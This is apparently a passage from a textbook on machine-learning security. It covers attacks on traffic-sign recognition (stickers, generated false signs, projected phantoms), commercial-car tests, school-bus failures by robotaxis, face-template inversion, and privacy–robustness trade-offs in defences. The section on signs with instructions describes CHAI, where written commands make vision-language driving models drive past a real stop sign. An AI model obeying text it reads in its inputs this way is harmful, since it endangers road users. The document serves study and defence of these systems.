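A car's software has to find a stop sign in a moving scene and recognize it early enough to brake, whereas a person at an office door usually stands still in front of the camera. However, the car's camera captures many images of the same sign, and the software may also have a map that shows where the sign is. Attacks that work well on a single image often fail against software that combines many images with a map.

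### From the camera to the brakes

Manufacturers publish few details, but a car that stops for signs without a driver's help generally works in these steps:

1. A camera behind the windscreen takes around 20 images a second.
2. A detector, a neural network that both locates and classifies objects, draws a box around each sign it finds and gives it a label and a score. The rest of the image counts as background.
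3. Tracking software links the boxes that show the same sign in successive images, so that one bad image does not make the sign vanish. Some systems also remember the sign and its position for longer.
4. If the car has a detailed map, the software checks the detected sign against it. The map may also list signs that the camera has not picked up.
5. A planner combines the sign with other information, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and chooses a speed and a path.
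6. A controller carries out the plan by braking.

Many cars on sale only display recognized signs on the dashboard, and the driver does the braking. Most tests on commercial cars have measured what appeared on the display.

The distance at which a detector recognises a stop sign matters as much as its accuracy. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 14 metres a second. It needs about 32 metres to stop with gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, and about 14 metres with hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared. If the detector can first make out the sign at 60 metres, the camera takes about 40 images before the car must begin braking gently. A correct label in any one of those images may be enough, but if the first correct label comes at 10 metres, even hard braking won't stop the car before it reaches the sign.

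### Four ways to drive through a stop sign

A car can ignore a stop sign because of a mistake in the detector, the planner or the map.

| What happens | Example | Misclassification? |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is not detected | stickers make the detector treat it as background | yes |
| The sign is misread | the detector labels it a speed limit sign | yes |
| The sign is detected but overruled | the planner decides that the car may roll through | no |
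| The sign is missing from the map | the highway authority put it up after the last survey, and the planner relies on the map | no |

A missed sign is a misclassification because the detector has, in effect, classified that part of the image as background. When the planner overrides a detected sign, the classifier has still worked correctly. A gap in the map matters most in a car that gives its map more weight than its camera. The map can also prevent an accident if it lists a sign that the camera missed.

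An attacker could cause any of these failures. Someone who deletes the sign from the map database or rewrites the planner's code needs no adversarial example, and either change is a loss of integrity even under the narrow definition in FIPS 199. Each failure can also happen by accident, and a witness at the junction would see the same thing in every case. To find out what went wrong, an investigator needs a record of the detector's output, the map, and the planner's decision.

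Research on attacks concentrates on the detector. A hiding attack makes the car miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that is not there. Researchers have recently focused less on making the car mistake one sign for another, although that was the aim of the best-known early experiment.

### Stickers on a real sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier would label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. They adapted the usual search for adversarial examples to an outdoor object. To decide where to put the stickers, they first computed an attack over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, and saw where the changes were concentrated. They then limited the attack to those areas and used shapes that resembled graffiti.

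The stickers had to work at different distances and angles and in different light, so the researchers minimized the average loss over photographs taken under these conditions and artificially altered copies of them. They also penalized colours that a printer cannot reproduce, as Sharif and colleagues had done for their glasses.

In stationary tests, the classifier misclassified the altered stop sign as a speed limit sign at all 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres from the sign. The researchers then filmed the sign with a phone fixed to a car as they drove towards it at up to 20 miles an hour. They ran the classifier on every tenth frame, and it made the same error in 84.8% of them. It had classified an unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame.

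Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves, for 17 types of sign, and had full access to it. They also cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they cropped the images partly at random, the classifier's rate of giving the chosen label fell to 70%, though it still gave some wrong label in 90% of cases. Its confidence was sometimes low. From one position, it gave the speed limit 37% and "stop" 31%. Software with a confidence threshold of 50% would have reported neither, so the car would have missed the sign instead of misreading it.

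A car has to find a stop sign in the whole camera image, because nobody crops the image to the sign first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors, which work on whole images. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their experiment, and that they had since extended the attack to a detector called YOLO. Neither side disputed that the stickers fooled the classifier, only whether the result applied to cars.

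In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman tested altered speed limit signs on a production car. They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time could not recognize any other kind. They could see only the car's final output, so they designed the signs to fool their own classifiers. They limited the changes to shades of grey, which could pass for wear or sun damage. They had expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work on an unknown classifier, but they report that the car consistently misidentified some of them as it drove past.

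### Four commercial cars

These experiments left open whether a published attack would work on cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, each of a different brand. They chose three hiding attacks that had already worked on machine learning models other than the ones they were designed for, including a later version of the sticker attack by Eykholt's group. None of the attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. They designed each attack separately against two substitute machine learning models, producing six sets of stickers for each type of sign.

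The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A driver approached each sign three times at 5 miles an hour, starting about 50 metres away. The attack succeeded if the sign did not appear on the display when the driver needed it: before passing a stop sign, or when passing a speed limit sign.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked | Does the car remember signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
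| 1 | stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| 2 | stop | 2 of 6 | yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | yes |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked in all three runs with the other two, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models.

The published success rates also failed to predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, even though its inventors had demonstrated it on a commercial vehicle. The attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%, hid the stop sign from the second car every time when Wang and colleagues used one of the substitute models and never when they used the other, so the average understates the risk to that car.

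The averages are not quite comparable, because the original papers mostly counted the share of images in which a model missed the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to the sign. For stop signs alone, 2 of 12 combinations worked, or about 17%. With only three runs, an attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail every time in about 5% of cases, so a single zero in the table is weak evidence, although 28 zeros together are much stronger evidence.

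Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because the estimate includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. However, the failures can't be due to maps. No map shows a temporary sign on a car park roof, so the cars had only their cameras to detect the signs.

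### How cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that some cars were storing the signs they had detected. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars responded to the missing sign every time. A speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot, and a stop sign stayed on the display until then.

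Ordinary tracking software keeps an object in memory for at most about three seconds after last detecting it. These cars kept the stop sign in memory until they had passed it, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

Memory of this kind has opposite effects on the two attacks. To hide a sign, the attacker must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, because one detection is enough to store it. To make a false sign appear, he only has to succeed once. Suppose there are $k$ such moments, the attack works with probability $p$ at each, and the moments are independent. Then

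$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With ten moments, the results are as follows.

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Making a false sign appear |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00001% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the stop sign at each moment has only about a 35% chance of hiding it for the vehicle's whole approach. An attack that makes a false sign appear, with the same chance of success at each moment, almost always succeeds at least once during the approach.

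Real detection moments are not independent, because successive images show the same stickers in the same light. If an attack either worked throughout an approach or not at all, a 90% rate would give both hiding and appearing attacks a 90% chance of success over the whole approach. The car park tests suggest some dependence, since every combination gave the same result all three times. A hiding attack with a 90% rate therefore probably has between a 35% and a 90% chance of success over a whole approach.

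In Wang and colleagues' more detailed version of the model, the success rate varies with distance. The car covers $vt$ metres during each moment, where $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to store a sign. The number of moments therefore depends on $v$, $t$, and the distance at which the car can detect the sign. Wang and colleagues tested the rebuilt sticker attack against a detector to which they had full access.

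| Distance from the sign | Images in which the attack hid it |
|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% |

The six attack success rates in the table average 56.8%, but their product is only 0.65%. At 30 miles an hour, a car that needs 0.37 seconds to store a sign travels about 5 metres in that time, so each row of the table represents one moment. Wang and colleagues report a figure of 6.6% when averaging over several speeds and storage times.

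This measure suits a dashboard display better than it suits braking. Most of the attack's failures occur within 15 metres of the sign, and a car at 30 miles an hour needs about 13 metres to stop even if it brakes hard immediately. The attack's success rate is about 65% if the same calculation includes only the three ranges beyond 15 metres. The display would show the stop sign in most of those cases, but perhaps too late for the car to stop at the line.

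The low speed of the car park tests may also have made the attacks look weaker. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres and has many chances to detect the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles an hour.

Memory cannot fully explain the low success rate. The first car did not store signs in memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, while the only car on which attacks succeeded did store them. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one potential major factor and say they could not determine the others because they had no access to the cars' software. Storing signs is still a simple defence against attacks that hide them, though it makes false signs more dangerous.

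### Signs that are not there

Wang and colleagues separately compared, on detectors, a hiding attack and an appearing attack from the same earlier paper. They reported success rates of 12.4% for the hiding attack and 64.2% for the appearing attack against unfamiliar models, after accounting for memory.

Later results on commercial cars fit this pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called DiffSign. DiffSign uses a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures from a written description, to make images that look like graffiti or a company logo but that a detector labels as a traffic sign. The attacker can put such an image on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

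Ma and colleagues drove two production cars past their images, placed either straight ahead or off to the side, ten times for each arrangement. An observer in the back seat saw the false sign appear on a display in 97% of runs. The false sign was a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour on one car and a "Children Crossing" warning on the other. One of the cars could not recognize stop signs at all, and Ma and colleagues do not report any test of a false stop sign on a commercial car.

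Ma and colleagues tested false stop signs on detectors outside cars and in a driving simulator. In the simulator, the car stopped unnecessarily for the DiffSign image in all ten runs, but never for the three earlier attacks they tried. They attribute the difference mainly to distance. The detector recognized the DiffSign image as a stop sign from 30 metres, but recognized one of the earlier images only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. Whether a commercial car would brake for the DiffSign image remains untested.

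Ma and colleagues surveyed 121 people about the DiffSign images. Only 21% thought that a DiffSign image contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But the disguise was imperfect, since only 41% said they might come across such an image in daily life.

An attacker can display or project a false sign instead of printing one. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the road. They also projected a road sign that set off false notifications from a Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device. Researchers call such images phantoms because they have no depth or substance. A car that stores a sign after a single detection could respond to a phantom long after it has disappeared, although nobody has shown that this caused the responses in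 these tests.

Projection leaves no evidence at the scene, but *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) states that projectors and lasers are expensive to deploy and work only in suitable light. Nassi and colleagues also proposed a defence that judges a detected object by its light, surface, depth and surroundings. For example, a stop sign in the middle of an advertisement has the right shape and colour but is in an implausible place.

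A hiding attack mainly violates integrity, while an appearing attack can also violate availability, as in Papernot and colleagues' example of a blocked highway. A fleet is particularly exposed because its cars run the same software, so an image that stops one car may stop all the others that pass it.

Robotaxis have already blocked traffic without being attacked. In December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked other cars (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). An attacker would not need to endanger passengers to cause the same disruption.

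### Signs with instructions on them

The detectors in these experiments relied little on the word on a stop sign. Ma and colleagues generated images from descriptions of a stop sign with one feature left out. Without the word "STOP", people recognized a stop sign in only 19% of the images, but the detector still found one in 82% of them. Leaving out the octagonal shape reduced the detection rate to 62%.

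Some experimental driving systems use the words on signs. They rely on a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and can describe a scene or choose an action. *CHAI* (Burbano and colleagues, 2025) attacks such models with signs that carry a command, such as to proceed or turn. An automated search looks for wording that makes the model act on the command. The paper tests the attack on models for driving, drone landing and aerial object tracking, and on a small robotic vehicle.

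Unlike stickers, these signs can make a car drive on even when the model reads every word correctly and recognizes a real stop sign next to them, because the model treats the text as an instruction. In terms of the four failures above, the stop sign is detected but overruled. No sign is misclassified, so a test of sign-recognition accuracy would not reveal this integrity attack. Cars with conventional detectors are not vulnerable in this way, because those detectors can only assign labels from a fixed list of signs and cannot follow written commands.

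### Why not just remove the sign?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that an attacker who wants cars to crash has no reason to use adversarial stickers, because he could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Neither method requires knowledge of machine learning, and both work against every detector, from every angle and in any light. The paper adds that signs fall over in the wind and that some junctions lack the signs they should have. Detectors also miss some signs under ordinary conditions. Designers therefore have to make cars that remain safe when a sign is missing or undetected, and such cars should be able to cope with the stickers too.

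The objection is strong against research on changes too small for people to see, which was its main target. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need such changes and found no compelling example. A vandal is free to use large, visible stickers like those Eykholt and colleagues used.

It is weaker against attacks that are visible but inconspicuous. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and may be easier to deny. A driver who passes a sign with a bag over it will probably report it, but many signs have graffiti and few people report it. Ji and colleagues stress that an attacker has to leave a patch in place for a long time, and they put theirs around the edge of the sign, where it doesn't cover the numbers or symbols that drivers look at.

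Stickers can also be more selective than knocking down a sign, because they affect only cars with a vulnerable detector. A missing sign endangers everyone at the junction, although human drivers can see that the crossing is unmarked and may slow down. Stickers would therefore suit the founder in Calo and colleagues' hypothetical case, who wants only a competitor's cars to crash.

The argument from ordinary errors depends on how those errors are distributed. If a detector misses 1% of stop signs at random, a car will rarely miss one at a busy moment, and the car behind it will probably detect the same sign. But an attacker can choose the busiest junction in the city and make every vulnerable car miss its stop sign all day. A safety system that copes with rare, scattered errors might not cope with repeated errors at a busy junction.

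Removing signs is also no substitute for an appearing attack, because an attacker who wants to stop cars on a motorway has to add something. Putting up a real stop sign would be simpler than using DiffSign, but human drivers would see it too, and the police would have no doubt about what he had done. Ma and colleagues give this as a reason an attacker might prefer an image that looks like an advertisement.

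Gilmer and colleagues are right that a car should be able to handle a missing sign. If the car's map lists a stop sign at the junction, the car can stop there whether an attacker has removed the sign or covered it in stickers. The map doesn't help with temporary or new signs, so the car depends on its camera for those.

### Failures without an attacker

The clearest example of a car recognizing a stop sign but not stopping was a deliberate feature of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta. The "rolling stop" feature let a car travel at up to 5.6 miles an hour through junctions where every approach had a stop sign, provided that the speed limits were low and the software had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Because the feature depended on the car recognizing the sign, training the software on more images of stop signs would not have made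 the car stop. In early 2022, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars and removed the feature with a software update.

Waymo's failures around school buses are harder to explain. US school buses have stop arms, small stop signs that swing out from the side while children get on or off, and drivers must wait until the arms fold back. In October 2025, after media reports, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

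In December, Waymo issued a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the company describes an incident on 22 September in which one of its cars slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Because the car slowed, a failure in the later steps of the pipeline seems more likely than a detector that missed the bus altogether, although the software could also have lost track of the bus's signals after the car slowed.

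Incidents continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 incidents, some of them after the recall, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. None of the Austin incidents involved a collision, and Waymo maintained that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

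In one of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, which Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarizes, the software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

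In this incident, the car had already stopped when a person gave it the wrong classification. A diagram of the pipeline that runs only from camera to brakes would omit this person, and a test of the detector would not have found the error. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the others.

Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect in 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents took place after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

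None of these failures is an integrity violation under the NIST taxonomy, because no attacker was involved, but they endanger a child crossing the road just as much as an attack would. A defence against adversarial stickers would not have prevented Tesla's rolling stops or corrected the remote assistant's answer.

Another Waymo recall, in May 2026, involved the same gap between detecting a hazard and acting on it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross, then slow down without stopping. While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo restricted where and when the cars could drive in bad weather and updated their maps.

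## Attack chains and defence trade-offs

An attacker who opens the office door or hides a stop sign has forced a wrong decision, but that may be only one step in a longer plan. He may have stolen information to prepare the attack, or he may want to steal something once he is inside. One could object that if integrity and confidentiality attacks enable each other, perhaps the two can't be told apart.

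Some of the literature conflates integrity and confidentiality attacks. Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues (2020) write in *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* that adversaries violate the confidentiality, integrity or availability of models by using inputs crafted to cause false predictions. That wording would mean that every attack works by forcing an error. Yet they go on to describe attacks on confidentiality as attempts to expose a model's structure or its data, which require no false prediction.

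The objection is easier to judge when each step of a chain has its own row.

| Chain | What the attacker does | Asset | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied model | copies a sign recognizer through queries | the model | confidentiality |
| | looks for stickers that fool the copy | none of the owner's | none |
| | puts the stickers on a real sign | the car's decision | integrity |
| Leaked template | takes an employee's template | the template | confidentiality |
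| | rebuilds her face from it | her likeness | confidentiality |
| | shows the face to the camera | the door's decision | integrity |
| False match | gets the door to accept him | the door's decision | integrity |
| | reads the files in the room | the files | confidentiality |

### From a copied model to a sticker

The first chain works because adversarial examples made for a substitute model often fool the target too, which researchers call transfer. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to obtain a substitute. Papernot and others trained one on the target's outputs for their queries, which is a form of model extraction. Other researchers trained several models without querying the target. An attacker who trains substitutes on public photographs of road signs can therefore reach the last step of the chain without violating the car maker's confidentiality.

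The linear stop-sign model from earlier shows why a rough substitute can be enough. It has 1,000 features with weights of size 0.1. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can lower the score by 2 by changing each feature by 0.02. Suppose that his substitute has the right sign for only 80% of the weights. His changes to those 800 features lower the score and his changes to the other 200 raise it, so the total effect is

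$$0.02 \times 0.1 \times (800 - 200) = 1.2.$$

The score of a real stop sign falls from 1 to −0.2, so the model fails to recognise it. Because a fifth of the weights in the attacker's substitute model have the wrong sign, he would have to change each feature by about 0.033 instead of 0.02 to lower the score by the full 2, which would make the change somewhat more visible. If half the weights had the wrong sign, the changes would cancel out.

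Real networks are not linear, and researchers only partly understand why attacks transfer between them. Vassilev and colleagues cite findings that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. They also cite Demontis and others, who identified the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity as the two main factors. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's commercial email protection by training a model to imitate it and applying what they learned to the real system. Transfer often fails, however, as it did in 28 of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars.

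### Why hiding the model is weak protection

A manufacturer might respond by keeping its model secret. This denies the attacker exact gradients but doesn't remove the model's mistakes, which he can still find by using a substitute model or querying the real system. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and some use only the final label. Someone who owns the car can run that many tests in a garage. At the office door, the limit on attempts prevents a stranger from doing the same, and would do so even if the model were public.

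Some defences hide the gradients instead of the model. They add a component whose output changes in jumps or at random, so an attacker cannot use the gradients to work out how to change the input. Researchers defeated several of these defences by computing the gradients with a smooth approximation of that component. Tramèr and others later circumvented 13 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. A defence that has resisted only standard attacks may therefore still fail against an attack designed for it.

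Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cryptographic system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. If a camera's signing key leaks, the door's owner can replace the key. A sign recognizer has no comparable key. Its weaknesses come from the task and the training data, and because attacks transfer between models, a newly trained replacement will probably share some of them. Secrecy can still make an attack harder, and the tests on commercial cars suggest it sometimes does, but an owner who relies on it has no defence once someone finds a sticker that works.

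### From a template to a face

According to *LBFTI*, an attacker might obtain an employee's template through a database leak, a breach from inside the company, or interception in transit. A template is only a list of numbers, so he can't hold it up to a camera. He therefore trains a second network, an inverter, to turn templates back into faces. He runs photographs of other people through the same template software and trains the inverter to recover each photograph from its template. He doesn't need to know how the software works inside.

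Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018) tested an attack that rebuilds face images from stored templates in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*. At a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, about 95% of the rebuilt faces matched the photograph used to make the template, but only 58% matched a different photograph of the same person. The 95% figure is more relevant to the door whose template was stolen, because its system compares visitors with that same template. If the employee enrolled at another building with a different photograph, the 58% figure better reflects the risk there.

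Those tests compared image files, but a door system captures faces with a camera. Shahreza and Marcel have since rebuilt three-dimensional faces from templates, and presented rebuilt faces to recognition systems as printed photographs and on screens. If the door system has presentation attack detection, such a photograph would have to get past that too.

Recent attacks aim to rebuild sharper faces that fool more recognition systems. In *CLIP-FTI*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier methods blurred the eyes, nose and mouth. They combine the leaked template with descriptions of facial features from CLIP, a model that links images with text, and pass the result to a face generator. They report more accurate identification and better transfer to other recognition systems than earlier attacks. *LBFTI* (2026) likewise requires a rebuilt face to pass the threshold of a recognition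 model not used to train the inverter.

*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts an inversion as successful if a different recognition model gives the rebuilt face and the real one a cosine similarity above about 0.11. That threshold was chosen to balance false matches against false non-matches. An office door that allows only 1 false match in 10,000 would normally need a higher threshold, so a rebuilt face that passes the test might not open the door.

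An attacker doesn't need an employee's template to impersonate her, because he can photograph her in the street. A stolen template database is more useful to him because it covers the whole staff at once, perhaps with names attached. The theft also harms employees whom nobody impersonates, because the attacker can reconstruct a face from its template and use it to find the person on social media. In that case, only confidentiality is lost.

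### From a false match to private records

Suppose the door leads to the personnel office and opens for a stranger because the system has matched him with Alice. The door's decision has lost its integrity, but the personnel files remain confidential until he reads them. A locked cabinet or an encrypted disk may prevent that.

A phone may leave no such gap. If a face match releases the key that decrypts the phone's storage, a false match exposes the owner's messages and photographs at once. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the phone decrypts the data for anyone whose face it accepts. The owner can restore the gap by protecting the most sensitive files with a separate password. A false match would then unlock the phone but not those files.

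A system can also lose integrity without losing confidentiality, or the reverse. The people who tried to fool ID.me in 2020 wanted unemployment benefits, so a false match would have cost the government money without revealing anybody's records. Conversely, an employee whom the door has correctly recognized may read a colleague's file without permission, and a more accurate camera would not prevent that loss of confidentiality.

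One attack chain can also lead to another. If the template database is in the room that the stranger enters, he can steal it and reconstruct every staff member's face, including those of people with access to other rooms.

### A property for each step

The distinction between integrity and confidentiality still holds when attacks are chained. Theft of a template can enable a false match, but these are separate events, and each can happen without the other. In every row of the table, the property lost depends on the asset and what happened to it at that step. The clearest example is the use of a copied model to search for adversarial stickers, which is essential to the attack but violates no property of the owner's system.

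The objection is partly right about harm. An analyst who considers only how embarrassing a leaked template would be will rate its confidentiality too low, because the leak could also help an attacker get through the door. The rating should include what an attacker can do next. Breaking one link in an attack chain does not necessarily stop the attacker. Limiting queries makes the sign recognizer harder to copy, but the attacker can still train a substitute on public photographs.

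### Adversarial training

If secrecy gives little protection against evasion, developers have to change the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training as one of three kinds of defence that have proved resilient. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it and Madry and colleagues developed it further. It works as follows:

1. The developer takes a batch of training images with their correct labels.
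2. For each image, a program searches for the small change that most increases the model's loss, usually with repeated gradient steps.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, still with their correct labels.
4. The process repeats with new attacks, because the adjusted model has different weaknesses.

In symbols, the developer looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

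$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ \max_{\|r\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x_i + r,\, y_i),$$

where $J$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ limits the change to each feature. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. If each search takes ten gradient steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation. The model usually also becomes less accurate on unaltered images. And the training covers only the changes it has practised against, so a model that resists faint changes to every pixel may still fail against tape on a sign or patterned glasses.

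Defending against adversarial examples can also reduce privacy. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) trained face recognizers on 1,900 photographs of 38 people and tested them on 514 other photographs of the same people. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The table compares ordinary training with the method of Madry and colleagues.

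| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered test photographs | 98.25% | 96.69% |
| Accuracy on attacked training photographs | 4.53% | 99.00% |
| Accuracy on attacked test photographs | 2.92% | 77.63% |
| Accuracy of the better membership inference attack | 55.85% | 68.83% |

The training worked very well as a defence against evasion, but the model resisted almost every attack on photographs it had trained on and failed on more than a fifth of the others. An attacker can use that gap to guess whether a certain photograph was in the training data, by running an evasion attack on it and checking whether the model still recognizes the person. An attacker who answered "member" whenever it did would be right about 99% of members and 22% of non-members, or about 61% of an equal mixture. Song and colleagues reached 68.83% by setting a threshold on the model's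 confidence in the correct name.

Song and colleagues also measure membership inference by the attacker's advantage over guessing, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Adversarial training raised this advantage from 11.70% to 37.66%. They tested six defences against evasion, three of them with mathematical guarantees, and all six made membership inference easier. In the worst case, the attacker's advantage was 4.5 times as large as against an undefended model. They explain that these defences are meant to keep predictions stable around every possible image but can enforce this only around the training images, which gives each of those images more influence on the model.

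The experiment favoured the attacker in some respects. Song and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result and counted members and non-members equally. All the photographs showed the same 38 people, so the attack revealed whether a particular photograph was in the training data, not whether a person was. At a door that uses templates, the photographs at risk would mostly be those the supplier used to train its network. For a sign recognizer trained on pictures of public roads, better resistance to stickers may be worth the loss of privacy.

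### Differential privacy and robustness

A developer could try to stop the leak with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, but this may make evasion easier. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how defences against one kind of attack affect a model's vulnerability to other kinds.

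| Attack | Effect of adversarial training | Effect of differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | harder | easier, with exceptions |
| Poisoning | can still succeed | disputed |
| Model extraction | easier | unexplored |
| Membership inference | easier | harder |
| Data reconstruction | easier | harder |

Duddu and colleagues report that training with DP-SGD leaves the training examples closer to the boundary between classes, so a smaller change pushes them across it. DP-SGD can also make the gradients useless to an attacker, so the model seems robust until someone tries an attack that doesn't need gradients. Bu and Zhang found in one study that models trained with differential privacy were robust under certain settings, and Duddu and colleagues call for more work on when that happens.

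*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) supports the pessimistic view with a theorem. In the theorem, the loss under attack includes a term proportional to the amount of noise, and this term grows with the square root of the number of training steps. The theorem covers only small networks under simplifying assumptions, so it gives a reason to expect the problem in larger models but does not prove that it occurs there.

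Combining the two defences is also difficult. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that adversarial training produces several altered versions of each training image. Each version carries information about the same person, so the developer has to account for all of them when calculating the privacy guarantee, and training takes much more time and memory.

Differential privacy may help against poisoning because it limits how much a model depends on any one record, including a poisoned one. When $\delta$ is 0, replacing $k$ records can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of giving the attacker's chosen label to a certain picture. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, five poisoned images can raise that to at most 1.65%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is 148, so the bound exceeds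 100% and is uninformative. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) develops similar guarantees for backdoors. The practical benefit is less certain, since Duddu and colleagues cite evidence that the apparent protection comes from particular choices of noise and clipping.

### Hiding faces from model inversion

Newer tests have found a similar conflict between robustness and defences against model inversion. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) attacked face recognizers with full access to the models. From one undefended network, they rebuilt faces that a separate classifier assigned to the right person 88% of the time. The best-known defences reduced this figure, in one case to 19%, but also made the models more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Across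 three such defences, the relationship between leakage and accuracy under adversarial attack was almost linear ($R^2 = 0.95$).

Reducing the leakage by one percentage point lowered accuracy under attack by between 0.31 and 5.4 points, depending on how large a change the attacker could make. The upper rate can only apply to small reductions, because at that rate a 20-point reduction would lower accuracy by more than 100 points.

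Torp and colleagues attribute the conflict to the features a model uses. It may recognize Alice by the shape of her face, which survives small changes to the image but also gives an inversion attack something recognizable to recover. It may instead rely on faint patterns that predict her name and look like noise to a person. Inversion then recovers noise, but a small change to the image can destroy the patterns. To test this explanation, they reversed adversarial training so that it rewarded the faint patterns. On one network, the share of faces the attack recovered fell from 84% to 6.5%, and the model became easier to fool.

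This challenges Duddu and colleagues' conjecture that overfitting and memorization underlie most interactions between defences and attacks. Torp and colleagues deleted more than 97% of the pixels in each training photograph, and inversion still worked on the resulting models. They also trained models on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, and inversion failed. The shuffled-label experiment is the weaker evidence because each "person" in it was a mixture of photographs of different people, so there was no single face to recover. Memorization may still explain membership inference, where the attacker wants to detect one record rather than recover a typical face.

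### Defences that need a weakness

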